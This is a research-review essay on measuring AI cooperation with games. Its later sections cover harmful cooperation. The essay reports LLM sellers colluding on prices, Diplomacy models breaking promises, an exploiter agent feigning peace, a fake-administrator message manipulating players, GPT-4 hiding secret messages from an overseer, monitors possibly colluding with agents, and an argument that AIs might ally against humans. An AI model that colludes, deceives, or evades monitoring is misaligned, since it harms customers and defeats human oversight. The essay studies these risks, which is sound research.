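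Pluribus's results allow a rough estimate of how much of this was luck. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of a single hand divided by the square root of the number of hands. For the 10,000 hands against five professionals, Brown and Sandholm report a standard error of about 0.025 big blinds per hand after adjusting for luck. The adjusted standard deviation was therefore 0.025 × 100, or 2.5 big blinds. Their adjustment reduces the variance about ninefold and so the standard deviation about threefold, which makes the unadjusted figure roughly 7.5. For 3,799 hands, the standard error is then

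7.5 / √3,799 ≈ 0.12 big blinds per hand

or 12 per 100 hands. A 95% confidence interval extends about 24 in each direction.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48 | 24 to 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 20 to 68 |
| Grok | 38 | 14 to 62 |

All three probably had an advantage at this table, but their order could easily be due to chance. If the gap between o3 and Claude stayed the same, it would take about 270,000 hands each to establish that it was real. The true error is probably larger than estimated, because the models played more wildly than professionals do. In one hand, Gemini committed 500 big blinds despite recognising that it was often behind.

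The profits also depended on who else was playing. Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, about as much as the top three won combined. It joined more than 60% of hands and misread its cards, and the other models tried to play against it as often as possible. The results may reflect how well each model exploited one weak player more than how well it would do against strong ones.

The models cited statistics about their opponents' habits but often changed their strategy too much after only a few hands. They rarely planned a bluff, and many apparent bluffs came from a model misreading its own hand. Yet the models often called because they expected others to be bluffing.

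Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) repeated the same deals with the players in different seats to reduce the role of luck. Seventeen models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, in games of 100 hands. A model could win with one seating plan and go out early with another. GPT-5.2 came first, but no single style worked best. Gemini 3 Flash came third by playing cautiously, while DeepSeek V3.2 did well by choosing its hands carefully and betting aggressively.

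*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) had seven models play 50 short tournaments, 1,000 hands in all. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, $15,730, and Grok 4 came second with $3,705. The reported variation between tournaments implies standard errors of about $5,100 and $3,200 for these totals, so Grok's gain could be luck, but Claude's is hard to explain that way.

Singla and colleagues also scored the models on nine skills, and here Claude came only fifth. The best score for reading opponents was 0.46 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for bluffing and 0.89 for staying composed after bad luck. These scales measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive. Giving models their notes from an earlier tournament seemed to help GPT-5.4 and hurt Kimi K2, but with ten pairs of tournaments per model, neither effect was statistically significant.

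### What poker skill says about cooperation

Some of the skills that poker tests should also help in cooperative games. Players in both have to keep track of what they have seen, estimate what they haven't, and work out why others acted as they did. A model that misreads its own cards in poker will probably make similar mistakes in a cooperative game.

But a poker player wants to reveal as little as possible. A good hint in Hanabi gives the partner a lot of information, whereas a good poker strategy is to bet with both strong and weak hands so that the opponent is left unsure. Provost and colleagues criticise the models for being too predictable, but predictability could help a partner who is trying to understand them.

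Two-player poker also gives a program no reason to learn its opponent's conventions, since it can play the same equilibrium strategy against everyone. The program never has to divide a shared gain or decide whether to keep a promise. Affonso's results suggest that these omissions matter, because models that competed similarly differed enormously in how often they cooperated. A high poker score is therefore weak evidence that a model will cooperate well.

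Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle seem to make a similar distinction. They added two-player poker to their Game Arena in February 2026. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that poker's challenge is quantifying uncertainty and "isn't about building alliances." To test teamwork and negotiation, they added Werewolf, in which players must decide whom to trust.

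## Which games test cooperation between unlike agents?

Werewolf gives each player allies, but one team wins and the other loses. Most board games also end with one winner or one winning team, which limits how much researchers can learn from them about bargaining.

### How a scoring rule can spoil a good trade

Suppose A and B are about to finish a trading game, and B proposes one last trade that would give A 3 more points and B 6 more.

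| | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 20 | 18 |
| Trade | 23 | 24 |

Both players should want the trade if they keep whatever they earn, but A should refuse it if only the highest score wins, because the trade turns A's win into a loss. Better terms would not help, because a game with two players and one winner is zero-sum, so A has good reason to distrust every offer from B. With a third player, A and B could both improve their chances by trading, but only by reducing the third player's.

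Screwtape's essay *Competitive, Cooperative, and Cohabitive* proposed the name "cohabitive" for games in which each player wants to do as well as possible and doesn't care how the others do. For example, an investor who wants money has no reason to pay $10 to make Warren Buffett $100 billion poorer, but a player who has to overtake Buffett does. Cohabitive games can still contain plenty of conflict, since two players may want the same piece of land. The board-game designer mako yass, whose game Peacewager prompted the essay, later adopted the term.

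Counting only the winner also changes how players treat risk. Screwtape ran a market with play money and noticed that, near the end, players who were slightly behind made risky trades that would probably lose them money. Suppose a player has 90 points and the leader has 100. A bet with a 20% chance of gaining 20 points and an 80% chance of losing 10 loses the player 4 points on average. The bet is still worth taking if the player has to finish first, though not if they keep their points.

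A language model told to maximise its own points may still try to beat the other player, because its training data includes a great deal of writing about winning games. Researchers could check by offering it A's side of the trade above.

### What else a good test needs

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) sets out three conditions for a test of cooperation. All players should be able to gain by working together, skilled play should depend more on cooperating than on betraying others, and players should disagree about which good outcome to choose. A cohabitive scoring rule makes it possible to meet these conditions, but it is not enough on its own to test cooperation between unlike agents.

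Tests of cooperation should pair agents with partners they haven't met before. Melting Pot, a collection of small simulated worlds for agents trained by reinforcement learning, does this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes the procedure, in which agents may practise in a world beforehand but must then deal with unfamiliar players there. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that tested generalisation in agents based on language models.

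Researchers should also be able to change how the players communicate. They could allow full English in one set of games, a few words with fixed meanings in another, and symbols with no initial meaning in a third. Comparing the scores would indicate how much cooperation depends on a shared language.

The rules should be new to the models, so that they can't coordinate just by recalling the same strategy guide. Chess matches between models hint at this problem. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, and added a version of the game that starts from 20 different positions.

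Finally, the scores should separate skill at the game from skill at cooperating. One way is to run the same game under several conditions. The numbers here are invented:

| Who plays | Joint score |
|---|---|
| One model controls both players | 90 |
| Two copies of the model, with messages | 80 |
| Two models from different developers, with messages | 50 |
| The same two models, with random messages | 48 |

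The first row measures how well the model understands the game. Dividing control between two copies of the model lowers the score by 10 points, and replacing one copy with an unfamiliar agent lowers it by another 30. Messages between the unfamiliar agents raise the score by only 2 points, so either the agents can't interpret each other's messages or the messages contain little useful information.

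A high cooperation score may come from habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested language models in a game in which a group must contribute enough to a common pot to meet a target or risk a loss. Most models contributed roughly a fair share at every level of risk, even when there was no risk and so no reason to contribute. When everyone else contributed exactly a fair share, a single partner that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to miss its target. A test should therefore vary the incentives and the partners' behaviour to see whether the agent responds.

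### Do the messages matter in Diplomacy?

Diplomacy has long been the best-known test of negotiation for AI. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for "supply centres". They negotiate in private and then submit their orders. A unit usually needs another unit's support to take a defended region, so players need allies, but the first to hold 18 centres wins alone.

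In 2022, Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, scored more than twice the human average in an online Diplomacy league. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games among copies of Cicero to test whether its conversation contributed much to that score. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Those three sent unrestricted English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

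Players gained about 0.2 centres more in the best of these conditions, which allowed only messages about moves, than they did with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Cicero therefore seems to have gained little from talking to itself. But random messages give players no chance to create a code, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents could build one during a game.

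The researchers also ran 24 games with people. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games, compared with the roughly 14 they would have won if all the players had been equally good. To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the negotiation and counted an attempt as successful if the player switched to a move that someone else had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%.

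Human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They knew they were facing a program, which may have made them suspicious. The researchers' software flagged Cicero for breaking commitments less often than it flagged people, but about half of the flags were wrong, so this comparison is rough.

Language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The score combined the years France survived, the supply centres it held at the end and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of Kimi K2 with 40.6, and the small Gemma 3 12B scored 29.4.

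When the researchers banned messages, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to attack them, which would mean that the conquest-based score penalised o3 for being a reliable ally.

Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises four models made over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The models usually kept promises to leave someone alone, but broke 60 to 78% of their promises to support a unit or join an attack. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes rather than betrayals, because the language model that judged them counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and between 6 and 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

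Persuasion is hard to measure for a similar reason. A message containing a fake administrator's command shifted other players' allegiance more than twice as far as the most successful ordinary argument. A model could therefore seem persuasive because its partner has a security flaw.

Players still need conventions when messages are banned, because they have to interpret each other's moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game in which Diplodocus, Meta's program for Diplomacy without messages, entered one of Austria's home centres early, a move players would often take as an act of war.

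### Changing Diplomacy so that everyone can gain

Mukobi and colleagues changed Diplomacy's scoring to make cooperation worthwhile for everybody. In Welfare Diplomacy, each player earns points every year equal to its number of supply centres minus its number of military units. The game lasts a fixed number of years and has no overall winner, and each player tries to maximise its own points.

Suppose two neighbours each hold five centres for ten years. Both finish with 10 points if each keeps four units, or 40 if each keeps only one. But a player with one unit is easy to attack, so they have to make disarmament safe as well as agree to it. Two players may also have to bargain over a neutral centre they both want.

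Copies of the same language model played all seven powers. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved higher welfare than players that moved at random, but many other agents did not. Players seized far fewer centres from one another than under the standard rules.

The researchers then added an exploiter that behaved like the GPT-4 agent until the others had disarmed, then used a program trained on standard Diplomacy to conquer its neighbours, and finally disarmed to collect points. Even a single exploiter profited. The other models kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had started attacking.

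Measuring both welfare and exploitability helps distinguish robust cooperation from mere trust. But these models date from 2023, and each condition had only five games. Apart from the exploiters, every model played with copies of itself, so the results are weak evidence about cooperation between unlike agents.

### Allies with a limited way to talk

Some games give partners the same goal but make communication difficult. In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. The other six include a seer, who can learn other players' roles, and a doctor, who can protect players. Everyone debates in English and votes on whom to eliminate. The seer has to convince the villagers without making the werewolves suspicious.

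A model's win rate in Werewolf depends on its role and teammates as well as its skill, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used about 31,000 games to estimate how much each model contributed in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lowered their team's chances of winning when they played the seer, perhaps because they struggled to share what they knew safely. In the same study's poker matches, Gemini 3 Pro lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands, so success at one of these games doesn't guarantee success at another.

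Bridge players communicate through a much narrower channel. Two pairs compete, and before playing the cards they take turns bidding for the number of tricks they will try to win. A player has only 38 possible calls, including "pass", and uses them to describe a hand to a partner. Opponents hear every call and may ask what it means, so partners cannot rely on a secret code. A bid can also commit the pair to winning the tricks it names.

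In bridge, a bid's meaning depends on the partners' system. In many American systems, an opening bid of "one no-trump" means the opener has 15 to 17 points for high cards, whereas in the traditional British system it means 12 to 14. A pair usually needs about 25 points to win the nine tricks that earn a large bonus. A responder with 10 points who is using an American system would expect a total of 25 to 27 and bid for the bonus. If the opener were using the British system, the pair would have only 22 to 24 and would probably fail.

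*Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used one network to estimate a partner's cards and another to choose bids, but both partners followed the same bidding system. A better test of cooperation between unlike agents would pair programs with different systems. Researchers could then compare pairs that had exchanged written summaries of their systems with pairs that had not, on the same deals.

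The Crew, a cooperative card game, restricts communication even further. Four players must make sure that a particular player wins a particular card. Each may reveal one card per mission and indicate whether it is their highest, lowest or only card of that colour. Some missions change these rules, so researchers could vary how agents communicate without inventing a new game. *Transformer Based Planning in the Observation Space* (2024) trained agents on all 50 missions.

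*LLMs play the Crew* tested eight OpenAI models on ten versions of the game's first mission, with the same model in all four seats. GPT-5 completed every easy and medium version but only 73% of the hard ones, on which the other models did no better than random play.

Many failures in The Crew came more from poor card play than from poor cooperation. Sometimes a player already held the card it had to win, but the card was too low to win straight away. GPT-4o-mini led this card immediately in 26 of 30 games and lost on the first turn. GPT-4.1 Nano once played an 8 over its teammate's winning 7 and wrote that this would help the teammate. The Crew can test a model's teamwork only if the model understands the card game. It does not test bargaining, because the players have no conflicting interests.

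### Trading animals and sharing chairs

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a 1985 card game in which four players collect sets of animals through auctions and hidden offers. A player's score is the total value of its completed sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three sets worth 1,250 in total (3,750 points) beat two worth 1,800 (3,600 points). The researchers ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models and three hand-written programs.

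Gemini 3 Flash won 73% of its games in the main comparison. A simple program that tracked other players' cards and money came second, ahead of the six other models. The weaker models often wasted money, and DeepSeek V3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. All the models ran with low reasoning effort, so stronger ones might avoid these mistakes.

The game involves trade, but it is a poor test of voluntary cooperation. A player can challenge anyone who has the same kind of animal, and the target cannot decline to trade; it must either accept a hidden offer or make a counteroffer. The players also cannot chat, so they cannot discuss a deal that would suit both.

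Its scoring has the problem described at the start of this section. The instructions told models to maximise their expected score, but the ranking depended on who finished ahead. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a higher median score than the card-tracking program, 3,930 to 3,550, but ranked lower because it won less often.

MAD Chairs is a much simpler game about sharing. In each round, every player chooses one of a few chairs and wins only if nobody else chose it. *MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) covers cases with more players than chairs. With three players and two chairs, at most one player can win each round. The table gives the share of rounds each player wins under different patterns of play.

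| Pattern | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| The players take turns | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two players shut out the third | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| One player always wins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total gain measures how well the players coordinate, and the individual shares show how they divide it. Few of the other games separate coordination from division so clearly. Players can also form a convention just by watching one another's choices, so the game would suit agents with no shared language.

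Santos-Lang and Homan argue that the best players would take turns, keeping a record of who is owed a win. They report that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek all had room to improve in preliminary tests.

### Games that no model has seen before

Models can learn about any published game, so *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses software to generate new ones. The software combines different decks, betting rounds, auctions and chances to look at an opponent's cards, then writes a rulebook. In one game, a player may peek at an opponent's card but has a 50% chance of having to pay a chip for it. The software discards games that would last too long or favour one seat too much.

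Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its lead over the next three models was too small to be certain. In the 27 games the researchers could solve exactly, the five frontier models tested broke even against perfect play.

This largely removes the advantage of having memorised a game, but the main set has the same limits as poker. Every game has two players and is zero-sum, and the models keep no memory between deals, so they can't learn a partner's habits. The same software can also produce a market and a negotiation, which suggests it could generate cohabitive games too. The researchers have not yet tried cooperative games or games with more than two players.

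### How the games compare

| Game | Can everyone gain, with some conflict? | Did unlike agents play together? | How do players communicate? | Are the rules new to models? | Does the score separate skill from cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Diplomacy | No, only allies against the rest | Yes | Anything from full English to no messages | No | Partly, if researchers vary the messages |
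| Welfare Diplomacy | Yes | Only with exploiters | Full English | Partly | Partly |
| Werewolf | No, only within a team | Yes | Full English | No | Partly, through ratings for each role |
| Melting Pot | In some worlds | Yes | Mostly through actions | No, agents practise first | Partly |
| The Crew | Gains but no conflict | No | One hint per player | No | No |
| Bridge | No, only within a pair | No | Bids and cards | No | Partly, if pairs play the same deals |
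| Cattle Trade | Hardly, because the ranking rewards finishing first | Yes | Bids and offers | No | No |
| MAD Chairs | Yes | Unclear | Choices of chair | Yes, when published | Yes |
| Generated betting games | No | Yes | Bets and other moves | Yes | No |

Hanabi, Overcooked V2 and Yokai would get much the same answers as The Crew in the second column, because their players share one score.

No game meets every requirement, but Welfare Diplomacy would need fairly few changes. Researchers could have models from different developers play together, generate a new map for each game, and run the games separately with English, a small fixed vocabulary, and meaningless symbols. Starting with MAD Chairs would take less computing, since each round requires only one decision.

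### Do game results predict behaviour outside games?

A company that wants an agent to buy steel might reasonably question whether skill at Diplomacy is relevant. Mukobi and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how well insights from Diplomacy carry over to real settings.

The most direct evidence that games can predict how well models work together elsewhere comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), which measured how 41 models behaved in six economic games and found that these profiles predicted how well teams of models did on scientific work. Results can also carry over from one kind of game to another. Shadarevian and colleagues built six further games, including a market and a negotiation, and ranked ten models on them. The rank correlation between this ranking and the one from the betting games was 0.95, where 1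 would mean an identical order. The betting games predicted the new ranking better than a general leaderboard of chatbot quality did.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the scale of a game's payoffs affected how often models cooperated, even though replacing payoffs of 3 and 5 with 300 and 500, for example, leaves a player's best choice unchanged. The effect, measured across 12,000 pairings in five languages, varied with the model and the language. If a change this small alters the result, moving from a game to a real purchase could alter it much more.

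*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that cooperation rates in the same game ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the model. It concludes that a result from one model is not evidence about language models in general. The range strongly supports this conclusion, but it is not a reason for a company to avoid testing the model it plans to use.

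General ability is a poor substitute for testing cooperation directly. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), groups of ten copies of a model could help one another without giving anything up. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Across eight models, the correlation between capability and performance was only 0.16, although eight is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

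The evidence seems strongest for using games to compare specific models on related tasks, and much weaker for predicting how often a deployed agent will cooperate. The positive studies compared games with other games or with controlled teamwork, not with the results of real contracts. Affonso notes that nobody has tested whether models from different developers still differ in how cooperative they are when they negotiate in ordinary language.

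Failure in one simple game may not mean much either, since GPT-5.6 Sol had opposite results in Cat and Dog and Overcooked V2. A company that wants an agent to buy steel would do better to test it in several games with different payoffs and wording, paired with the models its suppliers run, and then let it make small purchases before large ones.

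## When does cooperation among AI systems harm others?

A company that buys steel wants its agent to work well with a supplier's agent. It does not want two suppliers' agents to work together to raise the price, though they might use the same abilities to do so.

### Sharing vans and raising prices

Suppose two delivery companies, A and B, each carry 100 parcels a day. Each delivery costs them $6, they charge $7, and the service is worth $10 to the customer. Their AI agents could arrange to share half-empty vans, which would cut the cost to $4.50 and let them lower the price to $6.50. Or the companies could keep using separate vans and both charge $8. The table shows everyone's daily gains, assuming customers send the same number of parcels in each case.

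| Plan | Company A | Company B | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete as before | $100 | $100 | $600 |
| Share vans | $200 | $200 | $700 |
| Both charge $8 | $200 | $200 | $400 |

Either plan doubles each company's gain, but the agents must agree on it and trust each other to keep to it. A could leave B's parcels in the depot under the first plan, or charge $7.90 and take B's customers under the second. A test that scored only the two agents would give both plans the same score, although customers gain $100 from the first and lose $200 from the second.

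Cooperation that harms an outsider counts as collusion only if the rules are meant to protect that outsider. If two delivery companies share vans, a third might lose business to them, but competition rules generally exist to protect customers rather than to shield rivals from a cheaper service.

### The case for cooperative AI, and its risks

Dafoe and colleagues argue that AI agents will increasingly act for people. The agents will therefore need to understand others, communicate, make commitments and take part in institutions such as norms and laws. Dafoe and colleagues also recognise that these abilities can help an agent coerce others. An agent that understands a partner can see its weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can often make credible threats too.

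They nevertheless propose that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and any harm to outsiders is a side effect. When everyone gets better at coercion, the improvements partly cancel out, while improvements in cooperation add up. Larger cooperative groups also seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones in biological and human history.

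The first two arguments depend heavily on capable agents being "widely shared". If only the delivery companies have them, their customers may pay more. The historical argument is less convincing, because many large states grew by conquering their neighbours.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide multi-agent risks into three kinds. One is *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together. The researchers trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. The two sets of rules told drivers to move to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

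In *conflict*, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which language models shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the best models kept the resource from running out only 54% of the time. Better communication should reduce miscoordination, but more capable agents could worsen both conflict and the third risk, collusion.

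### How language models set prices

Pricing experiments compare the sellers' prices with two benchmarks. The *competitive price* is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the *monopoly price* is the one that maximises the sellers' combined profit.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

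When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the benchmarks. Instructions that instead repeated the importance of profit led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. In 2026, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.79 with the profit-focused instructions, or 71% of the way to the monopoly price.

The agents tended to answer a price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, which gave each agent a reason not to cut first. The researchers also went back to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, so the aim of avoiding a price war was at least part of the cause of the high prices.

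These agents needed no common language because each could see the other's prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents also divided up the market when they chose how much of several products to sell.

### Does mixing different models protect customers?

Differences between AI systems that make cooperation harder might be useful when the cooperation is harmful. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient agents running DeepSeek-R1 set prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent prioritized immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. It was between 2% and 8% when one seller used a simpler learning program, which could not interpret the language model's pricing signals.

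A difference in size between the two models hardly mattered. A larger and a smaller model still priced 21% above the competitive level, with the larger one leading. Adding sellers eventually helped customers. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three language models, 11% with four and 3% with five.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers, running each combination 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the last column of the table, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

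| Sellers | Average price | Profit between the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Across all the combinations, mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model looks much more competitive than the single-model markets, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. Half of that market's runs also ended with profits clearly above the competitive level. Buying from different AI companies is therefore not a reliable protection.

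High prices did not always mean successful cooperation. The GPT sellers mostly let their prices drift above the monopoly price and lost sales. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described this as a stable cooperative arrangement, although each earned less than half the competitive profit.

Whether AI sellers keep prices high also depends on how a company uses the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets all the sales. Agents that set a price every round after seeing the full price history could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary and occasionally updated the probabilities with which they chose prices. These agents moved towards the competitive price when they played against copies of themselves.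 An auditor who checked only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

All these markets are artificial, but some evidence comes from real ones. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28% in German petrol markets with two competing stations after pricing software spread. Lee notes that margins rose only when both stations had adopted it. That software was much simpler than a language model.

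### Would AI systems side with one another against people?

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI have one system check another, in the hope that systems with different goals will not protect each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that systems far more capable than people would cooperate anyway. It describes several ways they might do so, each depending on a different kind of mutual understanding.

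| Basis for an alliance | What the systems must be able to do | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reasoning | Predict one another's choices without messages | Good reasoners can still choose differently |
| Inspecting code | Work out what another system will do | Large models are very hard to verify |
| Merging goals | Build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals | They must agree on the mixture |
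| Fast negotiation | Exchange offers far more often than people can | Speed does not make promises credible |

The essay argues that better reasoners should become more alike because there is only one reality to predict. Each could then treat its own decision as evidence of what the others will decide. Suppose an agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma thinks there is a probability *q* that the other agent will make the same choice it does. Cooperating then earns 2*q* on average and defecting earns 3 − 2*q*, so cooperating is better if *q* is above 3/4. An agent that treats the other's choice as already fixed would defect whatever *q* is, and decision theorists disagree about which way of reasoning is right.

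Systems that predict accurately can also still make different arbitrary choices. In Cat and Dog, Gemini and GPT-5.2 each found a "natural" meaning for the light, but their meanings were opposite. More capable systems might notice this danger, but they would still need a way to choose the same plan.

Simple programs can make credible promises by reading each other's code, as in a program equilibrium, but nobody knows how to prove comparable things about a large model. Hammond and colleagues describe many results on commitment and transparency between AI systems as still theoretical. The essay argues that superintelligent systems could still learn to state their own goals precisely and verify those of a shared successor. People who couldn't do the same would be unable to join the agreement.

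Even then, the systems would have to decide how much weight each set of goals gets, which is another bargaining problem between parties with no common measure of value. The essay accepts that each system might try to tamper with the successor in its own favour, but points out that people manage to make treaties and that cryptography might provide further guarantees.

The argument from fast negotiation assumes the least. The essay compares AI systems to rival colonial powers that understood each other better than they understood the people they colonised, and so made deals that excluded those people. But some AI systems may partly share human goals. One reader replied to the essay that these systems could form a coalition with people, as the Allies did in the Second World War, while the others formed a rival one.

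Anyone who expects AI systems to form an alliance must assume that they will understand one another much better than people understand them, and that they can reach this understanding before people can intervene. Skeptics must assume that the gap stays small, or that at least one capable system will side with people and can convince them. The pricing experiments don't settle the question, because a seller can see a rival's price cut in the next round and respond, while a system betrayed during an attempt to take power might get no second chance.

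### Messages that people can read

People are more likely to notice harmful cooperation if they can read what agents send each other. Requiring readable messages can make communication slower and more expensive, since it rules out exchanging internal states. But the tradeoff is not always severe. Agora's negotiated formats were much cheaper than English, and people could still read them with the protocol documents.

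AI agents can also send more messages than people can read. If 100 agents each send a 50-word message every minute, they produce 5,000 words a minute, about 20 times what one person can read. Companies would probably use AI systems to monitor most of the messages, so they would need to know whether the monitors could collude with the agents.

Readable messages can also conceal information. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5.

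Lee's sellers exchanged no messages, but they wrote notes to themselves. Words such as "collude" and "collusion" appeared in 23% of Gemini's notes and 21% of Claude's, but in only 0.1% of GPT's. GPT's market had the highest average price, and an inspector who searched the notes for those words would have missed it.

### Which remedies would help?

Readable channels are most useful when agents plan explicitly. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs in which agents that could communicate used their messages to collude. Records of such messages could help an investigator, but agents that only watch each other's prices may leave no such records.

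Common norms work well against miscoordination. A single rule about which side to move to would probably have prevented most of the failures with emergency vehicles. But sellers could also use a norm such as "never undercut a competitor" to keep prices high, so it matters who writes the norms and who enforces them.

Telling agents not to collude may not stop them. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so the effect probably depends on the model and the wording.

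Keppo and colleagues favour judging agents by their prices, because high prices harm customers whatever reasoning produced them. Under Lee's formula for customers' gains, customers lose about 65% of their gain when all four sellers move from the competitive to the monopoly price, or roughly $1.38 for every extra dollar the sellers earn. At the price of 3.00, where some Gemini markets got stuck, customers lose about 98% of their gain, and the sellers are worse off too.

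Outside a laboratory, nobody knows the competitive price exactly. A regulator would have to estimate it from costs, similar markets or prices from before the software arrived, and customers may already have paid too much by the time it does. The regulator also can't tell from high prices alone who is responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did most to keep prices high but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and won more sales.

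Researchers can measure effects on outsiders more easily before agents go into use, because they know the costs and benefits in a simulated market. They could give the same two agents the chance to share vans and to raise prices, and record how much the customers and the companies each gain. If the agents shared vans but kept competing on price, they would have cooperated without colluding.
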